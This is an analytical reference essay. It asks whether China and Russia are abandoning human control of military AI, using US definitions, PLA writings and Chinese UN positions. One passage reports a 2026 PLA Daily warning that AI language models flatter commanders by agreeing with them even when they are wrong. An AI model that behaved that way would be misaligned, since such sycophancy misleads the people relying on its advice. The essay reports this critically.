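# Are China and Russia giving up human control of military AI? The evidence and how it is read

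## What the claim says, and what would count as evidence for it

Human control of military AI means people's ability to decide, limit and stop what a weapon or a military AI system does. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about how much of it is necessary, mostly with autonomous weapon systems in mind. Once a person has activated such a weapon, it identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The oldest examples are fairly simple. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. The international lawyer Sari (2026) observes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that militaries have so far mainly used such weapons against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning allows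 software to recognise many more kinds of object, and will probably lead militaries to use these weapons against other targets and in other places.

Much American writing on military AI portrays China and Russia as countries that will not hold back. *Autonomous Systems in the Combat Environment* (The Strategy Bridge, 2020) says that neither country adheres to policies like the American ones, and reports a fear that this will leave the United States at a long-term disadvantage. A 2024 opinion piece in Breaking Defense said that neither country was "circumspect" about autonomous weapons and urged US policymakers to reassess their own reluctance. The Pentagon has since put a version of the argument into its doctrine. Its revised targeting manual of April 2026 includes a warning that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems",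 according to Bloomberg reporters who saw it (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, NDTV).

Taken apart, the claim has three steps:

1. China and Russia will drop human control over attacks.
2. Dropping it brings a military advantage.
3. Other countries must therefore drop it too.

This reference tests step 1. A reader can accept that step and still reject the rest. Step 2 depends on whether human approval is what slows an attack down and whether the faster attacks hit the right targets. Step 3 depends on whether any other response, such as jamming or air defence, would work better than imitation.

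People who make the argument often argue for step 2 and assume step 1. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision, and that an adversary willing to remove the person would run orders of magnitude faster. Its figures come from computer security, where the mean time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed exploitation fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. Those figures cover attackers of every kind and don't show what Chinese or Russian commanders allow a missile to do. The writer first raises the rivals' conduct only as a possibility, but ends by asserting that adversaries "are not waiting for us to decide". The Pentagon's sentence has a similar gap. It gives rivals' advances in AI as the reason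 for autonomy, but a country can advance in AI without letting machines choose targets.

The word "abandon" also implies a standard that somebody else keeps. The National Interest's *Would Russia Or China Unleash AI Weapons Without Human Control* takes that standard to be an American rule that a human must be "in the loop" when force is lethal. No such general rule exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "human judgment over the use of force", which, according to a companion note from the Congressional Research Service (2026), means that a person assesses the situation and decides to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. Even that standard may shift, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, as Senator Gallego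 (2026) noted in a worried letter to the defense secretary. A Russian officer who sends a weapon to find tanks by itself inside an area he has marked out may be doing nothing that American policy forbids, so a charge that sets Russia apart has to specify more than that its weapons are autonomous.

### In, on and out of the loop

Governments have worked on definitions mainly in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A CCW Group of Governmental Experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons for years. In September 2026 it agreed on a description of them, and in November the parties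 gave it two more years to develop an instrument that may or may not be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) defines the three terms usually used to classify weapons by the operator's role. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack, and the weapon engages only what that person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person can intervene once the weapon is active.

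One drone can work in all three ways. A hypothetical example is a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target) with a camera, a radio link to its crew and a small computer that recognises vehicles. In the loop, the operator watches the video, picks out a truck and orders the attack. Over the last few hundred metres, the crew may rely on terminal guidance, software that steers the drone to the target even if jamming cuts the radio. This still counts as in the loop because a person chose the truck. With a different setting, the software marks a truck on the screen and attacks after a countdown unless the operator cancels, which puts the operator on the loop. Out of the loop, the operator draws a search area on a map, loads a profile for military trucks and launches with the radio off, so nobody can call the drone back or know in advance which truck it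 will hit.

The airframe, camera and computer are the same in every arrangement. Jamming can even turn the second arrangement into the third without anyone deciding to, unless the drone is programmed to abort when it loses its link. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, makes the general point by calling the American definition "functional, not physical". A photograph of a drone or a list of its parts can therefore show what its users could do with it without showing what they did.

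Imprecise wording makes this worse. In The Cipher Brief's *Former Top NATO Commander Warns of Drone Swarm Threat*, General Breedlove describes the more sophisticated drones in the war in Ukraine as targeted by humans and then "autonomous in their attack". Under the definitions above, that is terminal guidance with a human in the loop, but a reader who skims will mistake it for an autonomous weapon.

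People still control some things about a weapon when they are "out of the loop". The crew of Israel's Harpy, a weapon of this type, programs it before launch to fly to a chosen area and circle there. It compares any radar signal it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives onto a match, but aborts the attack if the radar switches off. The crew does not need to know that a particular radar exists, but it has chosen the kind of target, the area and the moment of launch. Sari argues from cases like this that target selection is a long process of narrowing down candidates, most of which happens before launch, so even a truly autonomous weapon performs only the last part.

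States disagree about how much of that earlier control is enough. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft by the Geneva experts, lists limits on the types of target, the duration and geographical scope of an operation and the number of attacks, together with a means of deactivating the weapon in time. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye said in September 2026 that references to control should not be read as requiring constant, direct control in every phase. Two governments can both promise "human control" when one means that an operator approves each strike and the other means that a commander gives an order at the start of the day.

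In the same transcript, the chair of the Group explained that a weapon falls outside the description if the people planning the attack have themselves picked out the group of targets it is sent against, such as a particular formation. It falls inside if they have named only a class of target and the weapon determines which members of that class to attack. The imaginary drone would therefore fall outside the description if it were sent against "that column of trucks", and inside if it were sent against "any military truck in this valley".

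### Other uses of military AI

Most of the AI that now helps militaries choose targets is in decision-support systems, which analyse data or recommend targets and actions to people. The Pentagon's Project Maven, for example, detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite images and passes the results to analysts. By definition, at least one human decision comes between this software and any use of force. But that decision can involve little scrutiny. The Cipher Brief's opinion writer cites reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli operators in Gaza, under pressure to strike quickly, approved target lists from a system called Lavender that they had no time to verify. By that account, the operators had little control, perhaps less than a Harpy crew that sends its weapon against radars in an empty stretch of desert.

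So a Chinese contract for decision-support software is not evidence of an autonomous weapon, and a person's signature on a strike doesn't prove that a person controlled it. The line between decision-support software and autonomous weapons can also shift. CSIS's analysts expect that software directing many drones at once will assign targets and determine when to strike. Where it does so with no person in between, it meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon, even if each drone is simple.

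Nuclear command, the chain of people and equipment through which a state warns of, orders and carries out a nuclear strike, also needs separate treatment. Guerra (2025) worries about people deferring to a machine's advice and about shrinking time for decisions between the United States and China, and proposes a US law that would prohibit fully autonomous nuclear weapons. Political leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep the decision to launch a nuclear strike in their hands, however much freedom they give drone crews. Observers can therefore infer little about drones from an assurance about nuclear weapons, or about nuclear plans from evidence on drones.

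### Five things "abandoning human control" could mean

From weakest to strongest, a country might be doing any of the following:

1. Writing about it: its officers or scholars describe, or recommend, wars in which machines choose the targets.
2. Refusing to be bound: its government declines rules that would oblige it to keep people in control.
3. Building the capability: its engineers produce a weapon that can find and attack targets by itself.
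4. Fielding it: its forces receive that weapon and train with it.
5. Using it with no human choice of target: its forces attack, and software determines what they hit, nobody having picked or approved that particular target.

A country that fits the second of these meanings is not necessarily heading for the fifth. The United States is a good test case. Its targeting manual raises the possibility of full autonomy, so it fits the first meaning, and at the November 2026 conference it opposed the push for early binding rules, as Russia and Israel did. Yet a Pentagon official, asked about the manual, told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Anyone who accepts that assurance from Washington but treats a military journal and a vote in Geneva as proof against Beijing or Moscow is applying two standards.

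Officers everywhere write about future capabilities that their governments never fund, and an article by a colonel is weaker evidence than doctrine, which is weaker evidence than an order. A government may refuse a treaty because it wants the weapon, because it thinks existing law is sufficient, or because it expects others to cheat. The consensus rule makes a state's position even harder to judge, because a state that dislikes a proposal can stay silent while another blocks it, and a state that joins a consensus on a non-binding text gives up very little.

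A prototype may never work well enough for a commander to trust it among his own troops, and makers have an interest in exaggerating what it can do. Whether a working weapon is used without human choice depends on its settings. The Geneva description covers what a system "is capable of", in the chair's words, so a weapon can fit it even if its operators approve every strike. Proof that China has such weapons would establish only the third or fourth meaning. Use without human choice is the hardest step to establish from outside because, as *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes, public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack.

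The absence of the weaker signs proves nothing either. A government can affirm human control at the UN while a hard-pressed unit at the front switches its drones to automatic, though one such unit would not amount to a national policy. The available evidence also differs between the two countries. Russia is at war, and its weapons fall where Ukrainians can examine them. China has fought no major war since 1979, so whatever its generals intend, the only evidence about China that could currently bear on the fifth meaning would come from weapons it has sold to others.

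### Three readings of the claim

Whether step 1 is true is a separate question from what people are doing when they assert it. We can investigate the second question by looking at which sources they choose.

Statements that China and Russia are giving up human control of military AI can be read, first, as reports of what the two countries have been seen to do. If so, the sources cited should lead back to evidence of particular acts, such as a dated strike, a recovered guidance computer, a procurement notice or an order. What is said about each country should also differ, since the records differ, and should change as the records change.

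Worst-case planning means preparing for what a rival could do, whether or not it is likely. Sources of this kind would discuss what is technically possible and how damaging defeat would be, using "may" and "could" as the Pentagon's manual does, and would treat gaps in knowledge as grounds for alarm. A Pentagon official argued this way in The National Interest's *Can Chinese and Russian Drones Attack Without Human Approval?* when he objected that the two countries had provided no evidence of adequate safeguards. This is a respectable way to plan a defence budget, but it doesn't support the claim that the rivals have given up human control. It is also harmful when every country does it. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* reports that the United States, Russia and several other countries have sped up their programmes, each on the ground that it must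 keep its adversaries from gaining an advantage.

Mirror imaging is the assumption that a rival reasons as you do, or as you would in their place. If the claim rests on it, we would expect the evidence to come from the speaker's own side, such as American essays on machine speed, war games and worries about jammed radios, followed by the conclusion that China and Russia will therefore remove human control. We would also expect Chinese and Russian reasons for keeping control to be missing. The claim can involve mirror imaging even though it describes the rivals as free of scruples that hold us back, because it also attributes to their officers the speaker's own belief that war rewards whoever removes the human, which those officers may not share.

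Observation, worst-case planning and mirror imaging can all produce the same sentence, and one author can mix them. They differ in how they respond to evidence of restraint. An observer would revise the claim. A worst-case planner would keep preparing but should readily accept that the restraint is real. Someone who is mirror imaging would be inclined to disbelieve the evidence, because restraint makes no sense under the reasoning they have attributed to the other side.

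A guess about China or Russia that began as projection from American thinking can still be right. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service expect militaries to use autonomous weapons where communications are degraded or cut. A severed radio link is the same problem for a Russian drone crew as for an American one, so that reasoning applies well to other countries. American thinking is a much less reliable guide to how far another government trusts its own officers, or trusts software to act without them.

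## What Chinese military writers say about humans and machines in war

For about ten years, Chinese officers have published articles on how far an army should trust software to act without people, mostly under the heading of intelligentized warfare. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, uses this term for the stage of war that AI will shape. An officer can explain in an article why he wants or fears a weapon that works without human control, but the article can't prove that any weapon does.

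### Where intelligentized warfare comes from

PLA theorists describe modern war as a series of stages. According to *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the American research organisation CNA, mechanized war replaced human strength with machines and emphasized mobility, range and explosive power. Informatized war, from the 1990s on, emphasized the networks that link weapons and units, and the ability to deny the enemy information. In intelligentized war, software takes over some of the judgments and decisions that people used to make with the network's help.

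Chinese theorists developed many of these ideas by watching other countries. *Command Confrontation* (Kania 2025) traces Chinese interest in networked command to the Gulf War and NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. The debate about AI grew quickly in 2016, when Google's program AlphaGo beat leading human players at the board game Go and PLA officers began to ask what such software could do for a commander. In July 2017 a government plan called for AI in command decisions, and that October Xi Jinping told the Party's 19th Congress that the PLA should "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The defence white paper of July 2019 described intelligentized war as "on the horizon".

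Some of these ideas come from the United States. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, a Brookings Institution survey, suggests that Chinese efforts may have been spurred by Washington's announcement of its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to stay ahead of rivals through new technology. PLA writers also often explain the value of AI through the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the American strategist John Boyd's model of how a fighter makes decisions. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, note that the Chinese phrase "algorithmic warfare" echoes Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary. This makes mirror imaging harder to diagnose, because some Chinese writers have read American strategists and do reason like them.

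Chinese military writers say intelligentized warfare depends on data, algorithms and computing power. Sensors collect data about the battlefield, algorithms use it to work out what the enemy is doing and will probably do next, and computing power determines how quickly that happens. Some expect decision times to shrink from seconds to milliseconds. They also expect people and machines to fight in teams, such as a crewed aircraft directing a group of drones, and cheap swarms to exhaust expensive air defences.

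Nearly all of these writers think that fewer soldiers will be on the battlefield. This is a claim about where soldiers will be, and a drone with nobody aboard can still have an operator who approves every shot. A reader who assumes that unmanned weapons are outside human control will therefore find support for machine control in almost every article.

### Which texts carry authority

Party and government documents carry the most authority. They include Xi's 2017 speech and his report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, which called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". These documents set out what the PLA should build, and the passages on AI that Kania quotes don't mention who decides to fire. In 2020 she found that the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, had published no strategy for military AI. The PLA also had no known counterpart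 to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons. Its official dictionary of 2011 does define an "AI weapon" as one that pursues, distinguishes and destroys targets automatically. The entry is not an order to build such a weapon, but it shows that the PLA was familiar with the idea well before AlphaGo. China's papers for the UN talks are also official, but they are written for foreign governments.

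The PLA's National Defense University published the 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, a strategy textbook. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls this edition a decisive turn in doctrine. On Mayer's reading, the book ties AI to the Party's absolute leadership of the armed forces and presents AI as a way to speed up decisions at the centre without delegating more of them. If this reading is right, the book is the most authoritative public statement on the subject. But Mayer's essay is short, and it cites an American scholar's article, and no passage from the book, for the point about centralised decisions. It also claims that Beijing faces fewer ethical limits and can therefore deploy AI faster, citing a NATO strategy document, which can show what NATO has promised but is poor evidence of what Chinese commanders would permit.

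Most of what outsiders read is journalism. PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, and nothing appears in it without institutional authorisation, according to Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Authorisation is weaker than endorsement, since the paper has printed articles that disagree about whether machines will replace commanders. Articles by individual officers and scholars in other outlets have the least authority. Bassler and Noon call the theorists' writings, one of which promised that Star Wars would become a reality, "not authoritative". They reported in September 2021 that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization, let alone a formal plan.

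The most authoritative documents say the least about human control, and nearly all the detail comes from newspaper articles. The operational doctrine that would settle the question isn't public. In January 2022, PLA Daily marked the first anniversary of a trial outline for joint operations, but China has not released the outline.

### People in command, with loose control of the machines

Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched Chinese media for the terms "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" and analysed 52 articles published between 18 October 2017, the day of Xi's speech, and 1 December 2020. PLA Daily ran 69 percent of them. More than a quarter had authors at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest research institute for military science.

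Most of the writers expect people to stay in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, where a person decides when to start fighting, what plan to follow and when to stop. At the tactical level they give people only limited control, and they disagree about how much. Dong Wei and Gao Kai, in June 2019, have people choose the targets, assign the missions and define success, after which the weapons scout, strike and assess the damage on their own. Fu Wanjuan and two co-authors, in PLA Daily in January 2020, seem to limit people to supplying the software and data and setting the goals. One article apparently calls for a person in control at every step of the OODA loop, but the footnote for it cites an essay about Chinese emigrants, evidently by mistake, so readers cannot check the claim.

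A minority of the writers think that machines will eventually replace people because war will become too fast and complicated for the human brain. Pollpeter and Kerrigan don't say how many hold this view. They cite six articles in the passage, and elsewhere in the same chapter they cite five of the six to support the majority view that people will remain necessary. Lu Zhisheng, for instance, wrote in PLA Daily in October 2018 that automated systems would support commanders with information and plans, but in the same article he also imagined unmanned systems that would detect targets and attack on their own, based on a target's location, size and condition. Many of these writers hold both views, but about different levels of war or different decades.

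The majority's arguments also support less human control than they seem to. The first is that AI will always need people to invent, build and manage it, but the same is true of land mines, which go off without a human decision. The second is that war is a conflict between people, in which the aim is to influence a human enemy. That is also compatible with a weapon that picks its own targets. The third is that machines lack creativity, which is a good reason for people to plan operations but hardly a reason for them to approve each strike. Behind all three is the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the "decisive factor" in war, but an officer can believe this and still launch a swarm that operates without radio contact.

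Eleven of the 52 articles raise ethical arguments, mostly about machines that can't tell civilians from soldiers and about who would answer for a wrongful killing. Wang Yang and Zuo Wentao call human control "an intrinsic requirement of the ethics of war". Yuan Yi proposed in PLA Daily in October 2019 that one of the major powers should be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively, but did not name one. But the legal scholar Chen Cong accepted in 2018 that air defence may be too fast for people to take part in the decision, and assigned liability in such cases to the system's developer.

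This survey has limits that its authors acknowledge. Newspaper contributors, unlike those who write for research journals, often pay little attention to what the technology can do. Searching for two official slogans also favors people who write about such slogans, and may miss engineers who describe the same weapons in other words.

Kania's 2020 survey draws on a broader range of material, including technical papers and arms-industry announcements, and reaches a similar result. She found "no clear evidence" that the Chinese military was more inclined than others to pursue autonomy that removes people from decisions. She expected it to keep people in the loop, or at least on it, in the near term, mainly because the software was not good enough to do without them. That reason weakens as software improves. She warns that the PLA might put expediency before safety if the human became a liability,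 and notes that meaningful human control was a less established idea in Chinese writing than in American debates. She makes an exception for the strategic level, and for nuclear weapons in particular, where she considers it all but certain that Xi Jinping will stay in the loop for the foreseeable future.

In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) find "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of how people and machines should work together, even though Beijing has repeatedly supported a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons. This fits the newspaper articles, whose writers nearly all want people and machines to cooperate but rarely agree on what the person should do.

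### What has changed since 2021

On 31 December 2024 PLA Daily printed an article on AI and command that newspapers abroad picked up within days. According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a reprint of a Hong Kong report, the article argued that AI has no self-awareness, works within limits its algorithms set in advance, and can neither reflect on its actions nor take responsibility for them. It said machines should analyse data and suggest actions, while "final decisions rest with human commanders", partly because nobody can see how the software reaches its results.

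The article also recommends a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". Its example suggests that humans would do more than plan, since it says even autonomous missile defence typically relies on human operators for the final decision. The phrase alone would also cover a swarm that hunts for radars according to a commander's plan and attacks any it finds. American practice with missile defence is, if anything, looser than the article's example, since Phalanx can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for approval.

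One article could be an exception, so Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, searched the full text of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of keywords. The number that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. The number that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or the responsibility rose from 45 to 153, or from just under 5 percent of the articles on AI to about 6 percent. PLA Daily has therefore continued to insist on human command as it has published more about AI.

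Lim himself says that these counts show how often certain wording appears and are no substitute for reading each article. One of his search terms, "human-in-the-loop", could also appear in an article that describes the human leaving the loop. He finds almost no support for replacing the commander with AI, but he reports no matching count of articles that favour machine decisions. About 94 percent of the 2025 articles on AI do not state the principle, though most of them may have been about something else.

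The writers' worries have changed more than their conclusion. In the years after AlphaGo, they asked whether a program that could beat a Go champion would one day outthink generals. Since ChatGPT appeared, they have been more concerned with chatbots that generals might consult. Hu Xiaofeng, a wargaming expert at the National Defense University, suggested in 2023 that such chatbots could help with data analysis and decision support, and Kania cites Chinese researchers who propose command systems with several cooperating AI agents. In 2026 PLA Daily warned against AI "sycophancy", the tendency of language models to agree with their users even when the users are plainly wrong, which the article called a "severe threat" to command decisions, the South China Morning Post reports. According to Lim, the number of articles linking AI to the quality of its data rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025,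 and reached 71 in the first half of 2026 alone.

A commander who signs whatever a flattering program recommends is still formally in control, so the danger is different from that of an autonomous weapon. The Israeli officers who reportedly approved target lists without checking them were also formally in control. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, also raises the possibility that units in combat will rely on language models in ways that their peacetime manuals do not allow.

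Pressure to move faster has grown. After the US and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026, a PLA Daily commentary said AI-driven warfare had reached a "turning point" and urged the PLA to speed up. According to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, the commentary argued that a military had for the first time used AI in the whole cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis and target identification to planning and assessment. The commentator was praising decision-support software, and the evidence again came from watching Americans fight. That context matters when the commentary is quoted as a sign that China wants to remove human control.

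### Two arguments from Party rule

Many outsiders reason from the nature of the regime but reach opposite conclusions. One argument is that the Party would want to keep humans in control. It insists on its "absolute command" of the armed forces, and its leaders have long preferred centralised control. Kania infers that they may be reluctant to hand decisions to individual officers, "let alone machines". A weapon that chose its own targets would be outside the Party's control, and a mistake could start a war that Beijing did not want.

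PLA Daily gives less support than one might expect to the idea that officers defend human command because they fear losing Party control. Its articles defending the human commander mostly appeal to the battlefield and to responsibility. Lim counted more than 20 of these for each one that appealed to Party control. He cautions that the two kinds of argument are hard to separate in the PLA, where an officer who defends the commander's authority in professional language may also be defending his own standing against political interference. Still, if officers were mainly worried about Party control, one would expect them to mention it more often, since it is a very safe thing to praise in a Chinese newspaper.

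The argument is also narrower than it appears. It applies well to starting a war, to nuclear weapons and to any system that might act against the leadership's wishes, but badly to a missile that searches for ships within an area set by headquarters. Such a missile cannot disagree with its orders or defect, and a leadership that dislikes initiative in its junior officers might prefer it to them. Bassler and Noon report that Chinese theorists expect AI to improve the PLA's centralised decision-making. Party control could therefore lead to more machines at the front and fewer decisions for the officers there.

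Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), in *China’s AI Arsenal*, draw on thousands of PLA procurement requests to make the rival argument that the leadership does not fully trust the chain of command and may look to AI decision support to make up for weak and inexperienced officers. Since 2015 Chinese leaders have complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Xi has also removed much of the high command. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. That left the seven-seat commission with two members, Xi and a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

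The texts offer this argument little support. None of the 52 articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan read proposed AI as a remedy for the five incapables, and Lim found the idea almost entirely absent from eight and a half years of PLA Daily. The remedies that do appear are conventional. According to Kania, the PLA responded to the criticism with more realistic exercises against specialised opposing forces and reforms at the National Defense University. Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* reports that in 2026 PLA Daily was still presenting realistic training as the key to better execution.

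What we can infer from the silence depends on what officers are free to write. They have been able to discuss their colleagues' incompetence in public for a decade, so a writer who thought software could cure it could presumably have said so. The silence on that point is therefore some evidence that they don't think so. But nobody can write in the Commission's own newspaper that Xi needs machines because he doesn't trust his generals, so the texts aren't evidence either way on loyalty. The purchasing documents, which a later section examines, are better evidence of what leaders want.

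If the second argument is right, it would lead to software at headquarters that advises, monitors and perhaps overrules commanders, rather than to drones that select their own targets. But Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report that everything is going well, and that false reports about readiness or supplies would feed into the systems meant to correct human error. Targeting software that learns mainly from sensors would suffer much less, so if Lim is right, the purges would do the most harm to the headquarters software that is supposed to make up for them.

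The two arguments are compatible. A leader may refuse to let a machine start a war, distrust the officers who would fight it, and still have little concern about what a missile does in its last ten minutes of flight. Both arguments have an advantage over much writing about machine speed because they start from facts about China. But they are still inferences about what Chinese leaders ought to want, rather than observations of what those leaders have ordered.

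### One passage, quoted three ways

In October 2019 the website of Qiushi, the Party's theoretical journal, published Li Xu's "Intelligent Warfare Will Not Let People Walk Away" (Pollpeter and Kerrigan's translation of the title). In their summary, Li argues that commanders at every level must personally make decisions and issue combat orders. Li adds that autonomous systems might ultimately not need human control, but that only people can decide when and how to use them, and that total autonomy for machines would be "a disaster for the whole human race".

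Li's position is in the clause between the prediction of weapons that need no human control and the line about disaster: a person decides to use the weapon, and the weapon may then do the rest. This is very close to what the Pentagon's directive requires. An analyst who wants to warn Congress could accurately report that a writer on a Party website expects weapons that need no human control, and a Chinese diplomat could accurately quote the line about disaster, but either would mislead by leaving out that clause.

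Much of this literature can mislead when quoted selectively. The Takshashila Institution cites Wang Ronghui in 2026 for the view that winning takes human initiative and creativity. Wang said much the same in an April 2019 article, which also recommends placing autonomous weapons over a wide area in advance to wait in ambush for a surprise attack. A quotation about human creativity or the decisive factor in war is therefore no evidence on human control unless the reader also knows what the writer would let the machine do after launch, which most newspaper articles leave out.

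### From doctrine to practice

Public writing like this is good evidence of what the PLA is willing to have its officers say. In the Chinese military press, removing people from command is a minority idea, and the opposite view has appeared steadily since at least 2018. These scholars know of no public order or doctrine that tells commanders to give up control. Lim's series now covers more than eight years, so it would also reveal a change. It would be a real warning if the sentence about the commander's final authority became rare while coverage of AI kept growing.

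Chinese military writing is weak evidence of what units do. Writers can affirm human command in a newspaper without committing the military to anything, and Kania warns that some reports in Chinese state media may be meant to mislead foreigners. No article gives the settings of a particular weapon, the orders for its use when its radio link fails, or how many seconds an operator has to cancel an attack. China may have rules on these points in secret documents, or it may have none.

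The PLA's leaders also doubt that units do what the texts prescribe. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary regulations that warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Since the PLA has to forbid its units to invent exercises, neither its leaders nor foreign readers of its newspaper can assume that units will follow a principle about human control when it is inconvenient.

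## What China has told the United Nations

Countries have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva since 2014, so Chinese diplomats have had to be more specific about which weapons should be illegal than an officer praising human command in a newspaper. The diplomats' papers also commit the government in a way that an officer's article does not.

### From use to development

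A weapons ban can cover only use, or it can also cover development and production. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war, but several of its parties went on making and storing them for decades. A use-only ban on autonomous weapons would likewise let a country build, train with and stockpile them, so the ban would begin to constrain the country only in a war.

In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on "issues related to the use of LAWS", modelled on the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that China's next paper, in April 2018, left that support out. On 13 April, at a meeting of 84 countries, the Chinese delegation nevertheless announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol against the use of fully autonomous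 lethal weapons. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, an account of the meeting from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, records that the delegation stressed the ban was "limited to use only". The United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain had all rejected a ban, so China looked forthcoming by comparison.

On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania takes this as a sign that diplomacy was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons. She is probably right, but the contest didn't contradict the delegation's offer, which did not cover building them.

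China later also called for care in developing military AI. On 13 December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. According to CCAS's *China Presents Its Position Paper on Application of AI in the Military*, an Indian summary of Chinese press coverage, People's Daily called it China's first proposal for regulating military AI. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a November 2025 white paper from the State Council Information Office, describes China's proposals as a call for all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible in "developing and using" the technology.

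China went a little further in August 2022, when its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) called on countries to exercise "self-restraint on research and development activities". It also suggested a legal instrument against the worst weapons, again on the model of the blinding-laser protocol. That protocol bans the use and transfer of such lasers but not their development, so a treaty on the same model would leave research to self-restraint. In October 2025, China's delegation to the General Assembly's disarmament committee again called for restraint in developing AI weapons, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). None of these documents names a weapon that a country must not develop.

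In May 2026, Meng Xiangqing made a stronger statement as head of the Chinese delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore. Global Times, a Party newspaper, paraphrased him in English as saying that China "opposes the development and use of lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control". Taken literally, this extends China's opposition to development, whereas its delegation's 2018 offer covered only use.

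But a newspaper's paraphrase of an answer in Singapore carries less weight than a paper submitted in Geneva, and opposing a weapon is a weaker commitment than promising not to build it. The phrase "lack human control" could also cover either every weapon that picks its own targets or only the extreme kind that the 2022 paper describes. In September 2026 a Chinese delegate spoke briefly at a preparatory meeting in Geneva. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, the delegate welcomed the experts' report, hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for further work, and did not mention development. So China's wording changed in May 2026, but this would be a change in position only if the government repeated it in a formal document.

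### The five traits, and a weapon that fits nowhere

In its 2022 paper, China proposed that countries prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. It listed five traits of unacceptable weapons, the same five as in its April 2018 paper. We can test them on the imaginary loitering munition from the opening section, in its out-of-the-loop setting, where it searches an area for military trucks with its radio off.

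1. Lethality means that the weapon has a sufficient lethal payload. The drone carries a warhead, so it has this trait.
2. Autonomy means the "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". The drone has this trait if the task begins at launch. If the task includes the planning, in which the crew chose the area and the kind of target, it does not.
3. Impossibility of termination means that nobody can stop the operation once it has started. With the radio off, the drone has this trait.
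4. Indiscriminate killing means that the weapon attacks "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". A drone that reliably recognises military trucks lacks this trait. One that dives at any vehicle comes close to having it.
5. Evolution means that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. The drone runs the same software from launch to impact, so it lacks this trait.

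China's proposed ban covers only weapons with all five traits. Even if the drone's software were so crude that it attacked tractors and ambulances, and everything after launch counted as the task, the drone would have only four of the traits. It doesn't learn, so it would fall outside the ban.

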